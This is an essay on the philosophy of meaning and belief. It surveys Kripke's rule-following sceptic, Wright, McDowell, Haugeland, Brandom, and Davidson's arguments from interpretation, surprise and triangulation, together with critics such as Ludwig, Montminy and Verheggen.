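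Wright objects to an earlier step in the sceptic's argument. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land. Her intention covers cases she has never thought of, and she doesn't discover what it is by examining what went through her mind. If Jones can have an intention like this about the word "plus", she can answer the sceptic by remembering it. Wright admits that the ordinary notion of intention may be incoherent, but he thinks the sceptic has given no argument against it. If he is right, Kripke has not yet shown that Jones needs a community to mean something by "plus".

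### Whether a whole community can be wrong

If everyone in a village relies on a printed multiplication table that gives 1786 for 37 × 48, they will all confidently give that answer, although the correct one is 1776. By Kripke's conditions, they may assert that 1786 is correct. Comparison with his neighbours was supposed to distinguish Jones's being right from his seeming right, but the village as a whole has no other community to compare its answers with.

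Kripke's Wittgenstein can reply that he has said when the villagers may assert that 1786 is correct, not that their agreement makes it correct. Wittgenstein himself denied, in section 241 of the *Investigations*, that human agreement decides what is true. He said that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not agreement in opinions. Moreover, a villager who works out the sum by hand will get 1776, and the others will withdraw their answer once they have checked the working. This seems a good reply, but a solitary Jones could give it too, since he could take back an answer as Smith might take back her 28. If a community's readiness to correct itself is enough to make error possible, Blackburn can ask why Jones's is not.

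The villagers might make some errors that none of their checks would ever catch, and Wright and John McDowell disagree about such errors. In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), Wright argued that an individual's use of words is judged by what her community would agree on, and that there is no further standard for judging the community. On this view, nothing is correct beyond what the community would ratify. He later described this as a "thinner" notion of correctness than objective meaning would supply. By 1984 he thought that his book had relied too heavily on antirealism, the view that nothing can be true beyond our means of finding it out, and that it should have stressed Wittgenstein's claim that a community and a would-be private speaker are in different predicaments.

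Wright (2007) still asks what could constitute a rule's requirements, which must be settled before people give their verdicts if the rule is to guide them. This question is different from Kripke's, because even if it were clear that Jones is following the rule for addition, one could still wonder what settles the answers to sums that nobody will ever do.

McDowell replied to Wright's book in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984). He argued that if nothing makes a community's verdicts right or wrong, its members are only making the same noises at the same time, and agreeing with them gives a person no standard of correctness. McDowell thinks philosophers arrive at this view of correctness because they assume that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Without that assumption, one can say that a person brought up in a practice simply understands what its rules require, and that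 a whole community may get a particular case wrong. He still thinks understanding depends on shared practices, so his claim about the community is constitutive. The interaction he requires is initiation into a common language, after which people can hear what others mean without working it out from the sounds.

McDowell's position best allows for communal error, but it may do so by assuming what Wright wanted explained. Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, takes seriously the objection that McDowell has brought back *platonism*, the picture of a rule as already fixing every case by itself. She thinks he misrepresents Wittgenstein, but she doesn't think the community view is the only alternative.

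### Conformity and censure

Kripke takes it for granted that people agree and says little about what keeps them in agreement. Haugeland (1982) starts with what keeps them in agreement in *Heidegger on Being a Person*. He wanted to reconstruct Martin Heidegger's view of how creatures could share a social life, without presupposing that they could reason or use words. He imagines a community of conformists who imitate each other and are also censorious, meaning that they make sure their neighbours do as they do and suppress variation.

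Suppose the members of a group all crack nuts with flat stones. So far this is only a habit. If they also drive off a youngster who uses a round one, there is now a right way to crack nuts, and the youngster has got it wrong. By censuring some acts in some circumstances and not in others, the group in effect sorts both acts and circumstances into kinds. Haugeland says these kinds are instituted by *das Man*, Heidegger's term for the impersonal "one" in "one doesn't do that".

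The interaction here is richer than in Kripke's account, since the members must respond to each other's behaviour and change it. Haugeland describes how norms could arise, but he also claims that such a norm consists of nothing more than the conformity and the censure. The account explains how an act can be wrong when no one has stated a rule, but it explains less well which rule the act has broken. The group may have driven the youngster off because the stone was round, or because it was round and the season was dry, and its finitely many past censures may fit both.

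Haugeland later came to think that norms of this kind were not enough for objective thought, and Henry Jackman quotes his argument in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. If everyone in a society properly treats a bow as a greeting, then a bow is a greeting, and nothing about bows could show the society to be mistaken. But if everyone in a society has learned to class whales as fish, and does so properly by its standards, the society is still wrong about whales. Objectivity requires that people can do what their society endorses and still get the object wrong. Haugeland's early account therefore suits greetings much better than arithmetic or zoology.

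### Keeping track of each other's commitments

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), agrees with the early Haugeland that norms begin in practice, when people treat what others do as correct or incorrect. But he objects that individual members of a community, not the community itself, make these assessments, and they often disagree. Choosing whose opinions count already requires judging who is competent, which is a judgement about correctness.

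Brandom replaces the verdict of the community with *scorekeeping*. Each speaker keeps track of what others commit themselves to by what they say, and whether they have the right to say it. Suppose Jones points to some berries and tells Ben that they are bilberries and safe to eat. Ben thinks they are deadly nightshade. In his view, Jones thinks she has called some bilberries safe but has in fact called some nightshade safe. So Ben distinguishes what Jones thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to. Jones keeps a similar score on Ben, and no speaker's score is official.

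This lets Brandom allow that a whole community can be mistaken. If Ben is the only person in the village who recognises nightshade, he can hold that everybody else is wrong, and they can hold that he is. The speakers all distinguish between being right and being taken to be right, but they need not agree on which claims are right. The interaction required is an exchange of claims and reasons between at least two people. Brandom treats this interaction as constitutive, since he holds that the content of a claim depends on its role in the exchange.

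It is less clear what happens if Ben is wrong about nightshade as well and nobody in the village ever recognises the mistake, so that none of their scores records it. Brandom can say that anyone who describes the case and says that the berries are nightshade is keeping score on the villagers and finds them wrong. A critic will answer that the berries were poisonous before anyone described the case. Brandom would agree, because by his own score they were, but he doesn't think anyone can say so from a standpoint outside all scorekeeping.

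He also accepts that people can keep score well or badly, so his account of correctness uses the notion of correctness throughout. He therefore avoids Miller's complaint about conjuring something out of nothing, but he has no answer for a sceptic who wants correctness explained by facts that don't already involve it.

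## Davidson on belief and the concept of error

Brandom starts with scorekeepers who can already talk to one another, whereas Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker without first knowing his language or his beliefs. He concluded that the interpreter must be able to think of the speaker as mistaken. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he further argued that only creatures who interpret the speech of others have the concept of error, and that a creature without this concept has no beliefs. If this constitutive claim is right, dogs, babies and isolated agents have no beliefs.

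### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson called the interpreter's task *radical interpretation*. She has no dictionary and can't assume that the speaker shares her culture or outlook. She can watch what he does, and Davidson supposed that she could tell from this which sentences he holds true. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains why that is not enough to interpret him. If the speaker holds "There's a rabbit" true, he does so because of what he believes and what the sentence means. The interpreter could work out the meaning if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew the meaning, but she starts out knowing neither.

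Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which requires an interpreter to treat a creature as largely rational and largely right. The principle has two halves. Following the first, which he called *correspondence*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. If he usually says "There's a rabbit" when a rabbit is in view, she can conclude that he believes there is a rabbit and that the sentence means this. Following the second, *coherence*, she looks for an interpretation on which his beliefs, desires and actions mostly make sense together.

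An example in Ludwig (2020), *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, shows that these requirements can conflict. Suppose the interpreter has long taken the speaker's "rabbit" to mean rabbit, and their conversations have gone smoothly. One day he says "Lo, a rabbit" and she sees a hedgehog. She could decide that his word covers hedgehogs too, which would make his remark true, but then she would have to rethink many of his earlier remarks. If he can't see the hedgehog's head from where he stands, it is simpler to suppose that he has made a mistake. But if he walked round the animal, had a good look and still called it a rabbit, she would have more reason to think that he means something else by the word. Bennett, in a review of Davidson, describes a case of this second kind, in which a speaker says "connive" and his listener takes him to mean *conspire*. That speaker is also mistaken, but about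 the word and not about what anybody did.

Some psychologists think experiments have shown people to be much less rational than charity requires. In one well-known task, four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Experimenters ask which cards one must turn over to check that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Many students turn over the E and the 5, but they should turn over the E and the 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Ludwig replies that the experimenters can find this mistake only because they already see the students as reasonable people trying to do what they were asked. Some students may also have taken the rule to say in addition that every odd number has a vowel behind it, which would make it sensible to turn over the 5. So the experimenters face the same choice as the interpreter with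 the hedgehog.

It is harder to show that a speaker's beliefs about the world must be mostly true. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives someone about everything around him, and it seems that the victim could still reason perfectly. Davidson answered that because language is public by nature, an interpreter must be able to work out what any speaker means from evidence open to everyone, and that she could not do this unless the speaker's beliefs were mostly true. Ludwig doubts that the public nature of language requires so much. It would be enough if people with mostly true beliefs could interpret a speaker who believed similar things. Ordinary interpreters also know that they are dealing with other human beings, and can guess much of what human beings are likely to think. This criticism seems right, but it does little harm to Davidson's later argument about error, which needs only the point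 that interpreters must sometimes treat a speaker as mistaken, as the hedgehog example shows.

### From belief to language

Davidson did not number his premises, but the two papers together contain this argument:

1. A creature has a belief only if it has many other beliefs.
2. A creature has a belief only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it grasps the contrast between true and false belief.
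4. A creature grasps that contrast only if it interprets the speech of others.

Therefore, a creature has beliefs only if it interprets the speech of others.

The conclusion would follow even without the claim that beliefs come in networks. Davidson used that claim to extend the conclusion to desires, hopes and intentions, which he thought a creature could not have without a background of beliefs. He also used it to argue that a believer must have the concept of belief, because a creature with so many beliefs is bound to be surprised sometimes.

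Davidson did not hold that thinking is a kind of speaking, or that people can think only what they can say. He also admitted that he could not prove everything he needed, and in "Rational Animals" he put the word "argument" in quotation marks.

### The dog at the wrong tree

Malcolm thought that anyone who saw the dog barking up the oak would almost certainly be right to say that it believed the cat was there. Davidson replied that the dog could hardly believe this without believing other things about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No one of these beliefs is essential, but if the dog had none like them, there would be no reason to say that its belief was about a tree and not about a tall thing that cats disappear into. Davidson couldn't see how anyone would find out whether a dog has such beliefs. He also didn't think it would help to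 say that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Observers could then describe the tree as they like, but the dog must still pick it out somehow, and Davidson could not say how.

Ludwig calls this the argument from holism. It depends on the claim that only a creature with language behaves in complicated enough ways to justify attributing a whole network of beliefs to it. Ludwig thinks this claim is the argument's weakest point. Davidson concluded only that there probably cannot be much thought without language.

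Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies to Davidson using a comparison Davidson made elsewhere between interpreting people and measuring temperature. A bath can be at both 40 degrees Celsius and 104 degrees Fahrenheit and still have a definite temperature. Similarly, several human descriptions may fit a dog's belief equally well, because a dog has fewer concepts than people do and fewer connections between them. On this view, as on Pettit's, the dog's belief is coarser than people's reports of it, but that is no reason to deny that the dog thinks.

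The comparison is imperfect, because a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit and nobody has one for converting dog beliefs into English. Still, observers can learn more about a dog's beliefs than Davidson allowed. They could test whether the dog would also bark up a telephone pole, or whether it would stop barking if it saw the cat on the ground. They would then know something about how the dog classifies things, without asking it anything.

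Davidson accepted that we have no better way of explaining what dogs do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that this justifies the practice. But he thought these explanations could be useful even though dogs have no beliefs. Couto defends a weaker interpretation, on which Davidson did not mean to deny that creatures without language think, only that anyone could ever confirm that they do. This would make his conclusion a claim about evidence, which is much easier to accept. But it is hard to reconcile with "Rational Animals", where he wrote that we can go on explaining the behaviour of speechless creatures in this way while recognising that they do not actually have such attitudes.

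### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument that a believer must have the concept of belief is about surprise. Suppose a woman believes that there is a coin in her pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. If she only stopped believing that the coin was there and started believing that the pocket was empty, she would have changed her mind, but Davidson did not think that this alone would be surprise. To be surprised, she must notice the contrast between her earlier belief and her present one, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. That is a belief about a belief, so she needs the concept of belief to have it. Davidson added that any single belief requires a stock of others, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this sort. He distinguished being surprised from being startled, since a loud noise can startle a creature that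 has no beliefs.

Davidson held that a believer must have some beliefs about beliefs, but he did not claim that people think about their own beliefs all the time. Most of a believer's beliefs can be about things like coins, cats and the weather, so the requirement does not start a regress in which each belief needs another belief about it.

Donald Weiss described a case that seems to count against Davidson. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on earth. He has no language and has never interacted with another creature, and people observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal in his fire and finds that he can't hammer it out, as he always has with metal before. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had been reflecting on his own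 beliefs. Davidson complained that the words Weiss used for Arthur's movements already assumed this, but he agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and could reflect on them. Since Davidson held that beliefs require language, he had to say that Arthur was not surprised. He would have to say the same of an actual animal, however well it solved the problem.

Animals often behave as if surprised. In an experiment that the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh published in 1928, a monkey watched him put banana under a cup. Out of her sight, he replaced it with lettuce, which monkeys will normally eat. When the monkey lifted the cup, she left the lettuce alone and searched around the cup and the floor, and sometimes she shrieked at the people in the room. Her behavior depended on what she had expected to find, so she was more than startled. But she need not have thought that she had been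 wrong. She may have expected banana, seen lettuce, and gone on looking for the banana.

So Davidson has a problem however he describes the monkey. If she was surprised, surprise doesn't require a belief about a belief. If surprise does require one, she may not have been surprised, but then he needs a reason to think that every believer must be capable of surprise, and not just of changing its mind when its expectations fail. He said only that he thought this was clear. Ludwig gives a human example. Someone thinks there is a man standing on a hillside, walks closer, and sees a small withered tree where the man seemed to be. She knows that a man can't turn into a tree and that trees don't spring up in a few minutes. To be consistent she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she can do this by no longer believing there was a man, without thinking about her beliefs at all.

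The concept of belief does make a difference to what a creature can do after a mistake. The woman with the empty pocket can ask herself why she thought the coin was there, and trust her memory less next time. The monkey, if she has only expectations about food, can't criticise them. Malcolm drew a line at about this point. He held that the dog can believe that the cat went up the tree, but can't *have the thought* that it did, because that would take an awareness of its own awareness, which he believed only language makes possible. Davidson thought that believing already requires the concept of belief, and so denied that the dog could even believe it. Surprise gives a good reason to distinguish creatures that can reflect on their mistakes from creatures that can't, but Malcolm had already drawn that distinction. Pettit draws a similar one between following a rule and having beliefs like the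 pigeon's.

### What awareness of belief is for

Even if believers must have the concept of belief, it may not follow that they grasp the difference between true and false beliefs. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, asks whether someone could know that people have different beliefs, including beliefs that conflict with her own, without understanding what it is for a belief to be false. Suppose Tom thinks it is dry outside and is aware that Molly thinks it is raining. One of them must have a false belief, and the question is whether Tom must be able to understand this just because he is aware of both beliefs.

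Davidson thought that awareness of belief requires an understanding of false belief. Daniel Dennett disagrees, and Butterfill traces the disagreement to their different views of what awareness of belief is for. Dennett thinks it is for coordinating people's dealings with each other. To predict whether Molly will bring an umbrella, Tom needs to know whether she thinks it is raining, but not whether she is right, because she will act on her belief either way. The same is true if he wants to deceive her. For Davidson, the purpose of awareness of belief is to let people think of things as belonging to a world they share, which is the way it is whatever any of them thinks. This requires an understanding of false belief, because it requires the idea that someone's view of the world can fail to match it.

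Butterfill suggests that Davidson and Dennett are describing two abilities. A *mindreader* can tell which beliefs a person has and what she is likely to do as a result. An *interpreter* also knows why those beliefs give the person reason to act that way. Butterfill compares this with using a map. Someone might know that following a map of Bielefeld gets her to the university, and even tell good maps from bad ones by whether people who follow them get lost, without knowing that a map works because it represents the town. An interpreter is like someone who knows this too. She can explain that Molly should take an umbrella because Molly believes it will keep her dry, and this explanation uses the condition under which Molly's belief is true. On Butterfill's account, only interpreting requires understanding false belief.

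If this is right, Davidson was correct about interpreters, but that does not help him much. He needed to show that every creature with beliefs is an interpreter. His argument from surprise was meant to show that such a creature has some awareness of its own beliefs, and a mindreader has some awareness of belief too.

Experiments with children add to the problem. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The children then had to point to where Maxi would look for the chocolate. None of the children aged three to four pointed correctly in both versions of the story, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. If believing requires the ability to attribute false beliefs to other people,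 and if the task measures this ability, then three-year-olds have no beliefs, even though they talk and understand much of what people say to them.

Davidson could say that the task is too hard to be a fair measure, and some evidence supports this. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed fifteen-month-old infants an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. In some trials the toy moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she then reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to reach into the one where she had left it. But other laboratories have had trouble reproducing several results of this kind. If the results are sound, infants keep track of false beliefs when they understand only a few words, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this ability depends on interpreting speech.

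Davidson could also retreat to the modest sense of having the concept of belief, which is grasping that the world may not fit one's view of it. Roskies finds signs in both of his papers that he had this sense in mind, and in her section *Davidson's Master Argument* she adds that nothing in his account of interpretation seems to require the more demanding concept. Three-year-olds may well have the concept in the modest sense, but then it is harder to be sure that no animal does, since monkeys and Arthur also respond to the difference between what they expected and what they find. Roskies concludes that on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's argument, experiments can show that one or another of its premises is false. This seems fair, although which premise fails depends on how demanding one takes the concept of belief to be.

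Miguens, in *Conceito de crença, triangulações e atenção conjunta*, makes a related complaint about Davidson's picture of how thought begins. Davidson described creatures that react to the world and to each other without concepts, and people who talk about a world they know to be independent of them, but he offered no hypothesis about how a child gets from one condition to the other. Miguens fills the gap with work by the psychologist Michael Tomasello. According to Tomasello, children's understanding undergoes a revolution between nine and eighteen months, long before the one at three to four years in which they acquire the concept of belief. Infants come to see that other people have intentions, which can differ from their own and go unfulfilled. A child of this age can see that someone has tried to do something and failed, and so already has an idea of not matching how things are, which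 the child applies to people's actions before their beliefs.

### Whether only speech gives the idea of error

The remaining premise is that nobody could grasp the contrast between true and false belief without interpreting the speech of others. Ludwig reconstructs Davidson's reasons as an argument from error. To have a concept, a creature must have some use for it, so its experience or behaviour must provide occasions for applying it. A creature that talks with others has plenty of occasions to apply the concept of error. For example, the interpreter who saw the hedgehog made better sense of the speaker by treating him as mistaken. Davidson then claimed that no such occasions exist outside communication.

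The hedgehog example supports only the claim that communication is *sufficient* for the concept of error. Davidson needed to show that it is *necessary*. He wrote in "Rational Animals" that he did not know how to show this, but that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept of objective truth. In his analogy with how surveyors measure distance, a second person provides a second point of view on the same thing. He later developed this analogy into his account of triangulation.

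Ludwig argues that the second point of view need not belong to someone else. The person on the hillside has two conflicting views of the same place a few minutes apart. If she lacks the concept of belief, she can simply give up the view that there is a man there and keep the view that there is a tree. If she has the concept, it is obviously useful to her, because she can explain what happened by saying that she was wrong. She may also learn, for instance, that she tends to see people in bad light where there aren't any. Ludwig also gives the example of someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble, and checks her working.

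This seems a strong reply to Davidson's claim that he could not see any other way. Davidson could answer that Ludwig has described a person who already has beliefs about men, trees and hillsides, and that nobody has shown how she could have acquired them on her own. But the argument from error was supposed to give a reason to think she could not. If Davidson has to rely on some other reason, the argument from error does not support his conclusion by itself.

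Ludwig also suggests that one creature could identify another's point of view without sharing a language with it. People do this when they say that the dog is barking up the wrong tree. Davidson could object that the people who say so have a language, even if the dog doesn't. A better test would be whether an animal can attribute a mistake to somebody else. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a figure in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. The figure left while the man was away. When he returned to search, but before he did anything, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the figure.

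The apes seem to have anticipated an action that depended on a false belief. But they could have done this by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, which would make the apes mindreaders in Butterfill's sense and not interpreters. So the experiment counts against the view that keeping track of other minds requires speech, but it leaves open whether the apes understood that the man was wrong. The case for a second point of view without language is therefore weaker than the case for one in one's own past.

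Another of Ludwig's objections does not depend on finding a substitute for language. Davidson assumed that to have the concept of error one must have applied it correctly, and so must actually have communicated with someone. But having a concept seems to depend on what a person can do with it, whatever her history. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has the concept of a prime number asks him to pick out some primes, and it makes no difference where he learned it. It may also be enough that the occasions for using the concept seem real to the thinker. A brain in a vat with exactly the experiences that someone else has in conversation would be as ready to use the concept of error as that person is, though it would never have met anybody.

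If Davidson is right that only language provides a use for the concept, these points still allow him to conclude that a believer must have a language, but not that a believer must have interacted with anyone else. Montminy reaches much the same conclusion in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*. He thinks Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be capable of interacting with another creature in the relevant way, not that it has already done so. An isolated agent could then have beliefs as long as it could talk with a speaker if one turned up. To rule this out, Davidson needed an argument that actual contact with someone else contributes something to thought that the ability to communicate does not. He looked for one in how thoughts come to be about one thing and not another.

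## Davidson on triangulation: two minds and a shared object

Davidson thought that a belief that there is a cow in the field is about a cow partly because cows have usually caused beliefs of that kind. He was an *externalist*, someone who holds that what people think depends partly on what is around them. But the cow is only one link in a long chain of causes, which also includes the cow's birth and the light from the cow stimulating the retina. Davidson asked what makes the belief about the cow and not about some other link, and he thought the answer required a second person.

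*Triangulation* is his name for two creatures responding to the same object and to each other's responses to it. The word comes from his analogy with surveying. A surveyor can calculate how far away a tree is by sighting it from both ends of a measured line, and in the analogy language is the line that joins two people's points of view. From 1991 he also used the word for actual dealings between two creatures and an object, which he thought determined what their thoughts were about. (Pettit speaks of triangulation too, but means something different by it.)

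### How two creatures form a triangle

Davidson's example of the simplest kind is two lionesses hunting a gazelle. Each watches both the gazelle and the other lioness. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, finds five steps in Davidson's triangle, which the lionesses might go through as follows:

1. Each lioness treats one gazelle much like another.
2. Each responds to gazelles in a typical way, perhaps by crouching.
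3. Each comes to treat the other's crouching as the same thing on different occasions.
4. Each responds to the other's crouching, perhaps by circling round to cut off the gazelle.
5. Each comes to treat the other's responses to her own crouching as alike.

A lioness at this stage can expect a gazelle when she sees her partner crouch. Davidson called this *primitive triangulation*. It doesn't require thought, and he didn't think it gave the lionesses the concept of a gazelle.

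In *linguistic triangulation* the two creatures respond to each other in words. A child says "table" and her teacher, who sees the same table, agrees. When she says it of a bench, he tells her it isn't a table. Davidson thought this counts only if the child already has some idea that she could be wrong. Making the right noise in front of tables is not enough. He regarded radical interpretation as another example, since two adults with no common language also triangulate when they point at things and try out each other's words.

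### Where the lines of causes meet

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, distinguishes two difficulties about causes. The *distance problem* is how far along the chain to look for what a thought is about, for example at the skin or at the table. The *aspect problem* is which feature of the table matters, since it is also a piece of furniture, a brown surface and a lump of wood. The aspect problem resembles Kripke's puzzle about "table" and "tabair", but it arises for the things that cause people to use a word and not for their past uses of it. Davidson insisted that neither was a problem about finding out what a creature is responding to. Without a second creature, he thought, there is nothing to find out. His argument from common causes goes roughly like this:

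1. What a creature's basic thoughts about its surroundings are about depends on what has typically caused them.
2. If the creature has never interacted with another, nothing makes one link in the chain of causes the typical cause.
3. If two creatures respond alike to an object and to each other's responses, the object is where their chains of causes meet, so it can be what their thoughts are about.
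4. Interaction makes thought possible only if it amounts to communication.
5. A creature that can't think about its surroundings can't think at all.

Therefore, a creature can think only if it has communicated with another.

The conclusion follows even without the premise about where the causal chains meet. But if that premise is false, a second creature doesn't help, and the rest of the argument may imply that nobody can think.

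A second creature rules out some causes. When Ann and Ben look at a cow, the pattern on Ann's retina plays no part in causing Ben's response, so it can't be a cause their responses share. Ludwig, who had already criticised Davidson's use of triangulation in a 2005 book with Ernest Lepore, argues that too many shared causes remain. Suppose two people watching the news both gasp. The picture on the screen caused both gasps, but so did the signal in the cable, the broadcasting station and the reported event. Davidson once suggested choosing the nearest shared cause. Ludwig points out that this would be the light just in front of the screen, which isn't what they gasped at. Watching them every evening doesn't help either, because the signal passes through the same cable and station each time.

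Ludwig also argues that causes don't come already sorted into kinds. Ann and Ben may both respond to cows, but the causes alone don't determine whether cows are the kind of thing they are responding to. Davidson answered that human beings are built to find cows alike and to find each other's responses to cows alike. This is surely part of how people understand each other. But Davidson wanted an observer's evidence about behaviour and surroundings to settle what someone thinks, and Ludwig objects that he is now relying on what the observer herself finds similar. She must also assume that the other creature finds the same things similar. That is a safe assumption about human beings but not about every possible thinker, since some creatures might notice changes in a magnetic field that people miss.

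If inborn similarities can help determine what a creature responds to, they seem to do so for a solitary creature too. James notes that Davidson thought creatures were built to find objects similar, not the stimulations those objects cause, so a lone lioness would already respond to gazelles. James answers that her sense of similarity can't be wrong, because whatever seems similar to her is similar, as far as she is concerned. On his reading, Davidson's account of what thoughts are about can't be separated from his account of error, and thoughts have no determinate object until the two creatures share a language.

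### Walking round the banana

Ludwig suggests that one creature could triangulate with itself by looking at a table, turning away and looking again, or by seeing the table and then touching it. Montminy considers Robinson, a man who has always lived alone and says "banana" when he sees one. Robinson can also recognise bananas by smell, touch and taste. These routes all lead from the banana to his response and have no other point in common.

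Another reason to think that Robinson is responding to the banana is that it doesn't seem to him to get any bigger as he walks towards it, even though its image on his retina grows. Psychologists call this *perceptual constancy*, and something similar happens when the light or his viewing angle changes. If his experience were about the image, one would expect it to change when the image did. Montminy attributes an argument of this kind to Fred Dretske, and mentions experiments suggesting that some constancy is present at birth, before anyone could have taught it. Tyler Burge made constancy central to *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he argued that many animals without language perceive things around them as they objectively are. In his view, Davidson confused representing an objective world with having the idea of an objective world.

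Montminy doesn't think constancy or the other senses settle the matter. Robinson could be responding to any member of a large and varied class of stimulations, which contains every pattern of light, smell or touch that would lead him to accept "This is a banana".

Montminy then argues that adding a second man, Friday, doesn't settle what "banana" refers to either. An interpreter could take both men's word "banana" to refer to stimulations that come from bananas, and "ripe" to apply to stimulations that come from ripe things. Every banana is disposed to produce such stimulations, and only bananas produce them, so each sentence would be true in the same circumstances as under the ordinary interpretation. If Robinson says that he means the common cause of his response and Friday's, the interpreter can reinterpret "common cause" in the same way.

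Davidson already accepted an ambiguity of this sort. His mentor, W. V. O. Quine, had argued that nothing settles whether a word refers to whole objects or to their undetached parts. Davidson agreed, but did not conclude that people have no thoughts. Montminy asks why ambiguity about distance should be any worse.

Davidson does not seem to have a good answer. If contrived interpretations count against Robinson, they also count against Robinson and Friday together. If they don't count against the pair, presumably that is because bananas explain the men's behaviour better than stimulations do, which is just as true of Robinson alone. Bananas explain why he says the same word after a sight and after a smell, which have little in common except that bananas cause them. Verheggen defends Davidson's conclusion, but thinks that the distance problem is not a real problem and that creatures who have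 never triangulated can respond to distant things.

Verheggen does think the aspect problem is real. Even if Robinson responds to bananas, his word could mean banana, fruit or yellow thing. She accepts that Friday's presence alone doesn't settle this, since any number of people could give the same responses without settling which feature they were responding to. Her solution depends on what people can do when they disagree.

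### Disagreement and the idea of a mistake

According to James, Davidson's interest in triangulation grew out of an argument with Quine over translation. Quine thought a translator should match sentences by the stimulations that lead people to accept them, while Davidson thought she should match them by the objects. Dagfinn Føllesdal raised a problem for Davidson's view. An interpreter suspects that "gavagai" means rabbit, sees a rabbit and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker says no, because a tree is hiding the rabbit from him. If the interpreter looks only for as much agreement as possible, his answer counts against her guess, even though he just hasn't seen the rabbit. Quine's translator avoids this problem because the rabbit hasn't stimulated the speaker's eyes.

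Davidson later used the example to explain how the idea of error might arise. He imagined a troop of animals that usually react together to a threat or a treat, and he thought the exceptions gave them an opening for the idea that one of them was wrong. This suggests an objectivity argument:

1. A creature can think only if it grasps that things may not be as it takes them to be.
2. A creature with only its own responses to go on can't grasp this, because it has nothing to set against how things seem to it.
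3. Two creatures who have learned to associate each other's responses with objects can notice when those responses don't match.
4. They can understand the mismatch as somebody's mistake only if they communicate in language.

Therefore, only a creature that has communicated with another can think.

Davidson used the argument from surprise, among others, to show that thinkers need the idea of a mistake. The claim that a solitary creature couldn't acquire this idea is open to counterexamples, like someone who takes a tree on a hillside for a man and then discovers the error. Montminy adds others, such as a stick half in water that looks bent to a solitary Robinson until he sees it from another angle.

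Verheggen replies to cases of this kind with an example that Ludwig quotes. A solitary woman regularly picks blackberries from a certain bush. One day she finds a bush with no berries. She could conclude that the berries have gone, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen argues that whatever she decides will seem right to her, so she has no objective way to distinguish being right from seeming right. If two people find the bush and disagree about whether it is the one they picked from before, neither can settle the question just by deciding, so they have to talk it through. Verheggen doesn't think an animal could take the place of the second person, because the woman would still be settling the dispute alone. It is less clear whether a language model could.

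Ludwig replies that wrong decisions have consequences. If the woman wrongly decides that she is at her usual bush and sets off for home, she may end up at a cliff. She could perhaps explain the cliff away, but so could two people. Two people could also agree on the wrong bush, and Verheggen doesn't say that their agreement would make them right. She says that speakers settle between them what their words apply to, but not whether the words apply in a particular case. So the bush makes the pair's verdict true or false, and it seems that it could make the woman's true or false too. Verheggen would answer that nothing has determined which bush, or which kind of sameness, the woman has in mind. That is the aspect problem again, so Verheggen's reply to the counterexamples is only as strong as her solution to that problem.

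It is also hard to say what interaction between two creatures contributes. Suppose two lionesses don't yet think, and one crouches but the other finds no gazelle. The second may come to ignore the first without supposing that she made a mistake, just as Tinklepaugh's monkey could go on searching for the banana without supposing that she had been wrong. Davidson agreed that interaction was "at best a necessary condition" of the concept of objectivity, and that only communication could provide that concept. But creatures that communicate in his sense already have beliefs, and on his view they couldn't have beliefs without the concept. So interaction doesn't give the idea of error to creatures that don't think, and those that do think already have it.

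One reviewer of *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a 2016 book by Robert Myers and Verheggen, made the related complaint that the argument seemed to rely too heavily on language, since it is unclear why animals should lack the concept of objectivity just because they can't speak.

### Accepting the circle

Verheggen agrees that the account is circular but doesn't regard this as a fault. She treats Davidson's two arguments as one. Bananas have endless properties in common, so they can't by themselves determine what "banana" means. Speakers must settle it by counting some things as the same and others as different. To do this, they have to distinguish what is the same from what only seems the same, which requires the concept of objectivity. Only people who can disagree in words and resolve their disagreements can have that concept. So they acquire the concept as they come to mean things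 by their words, and neither comes first.

Her account is *non-reductive*, in that she doesn't try to explain meaning or thought in terms that don't already involve them. She offers necessary conditions for thought and meaning, not an account of how creatures that can't think could become thinkers. Sultanescu, writing with Verheggen, has used the same approach to answer Kripke's sceptic. They hold that there are facts about what Jones means but that nobody can restate them in other terms. Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, extends the approach to beliefs about value. He thinks triangulation can apply to these beliefs only if they answer to properties that are both normative and causal, so that values can affect people much as cows can.

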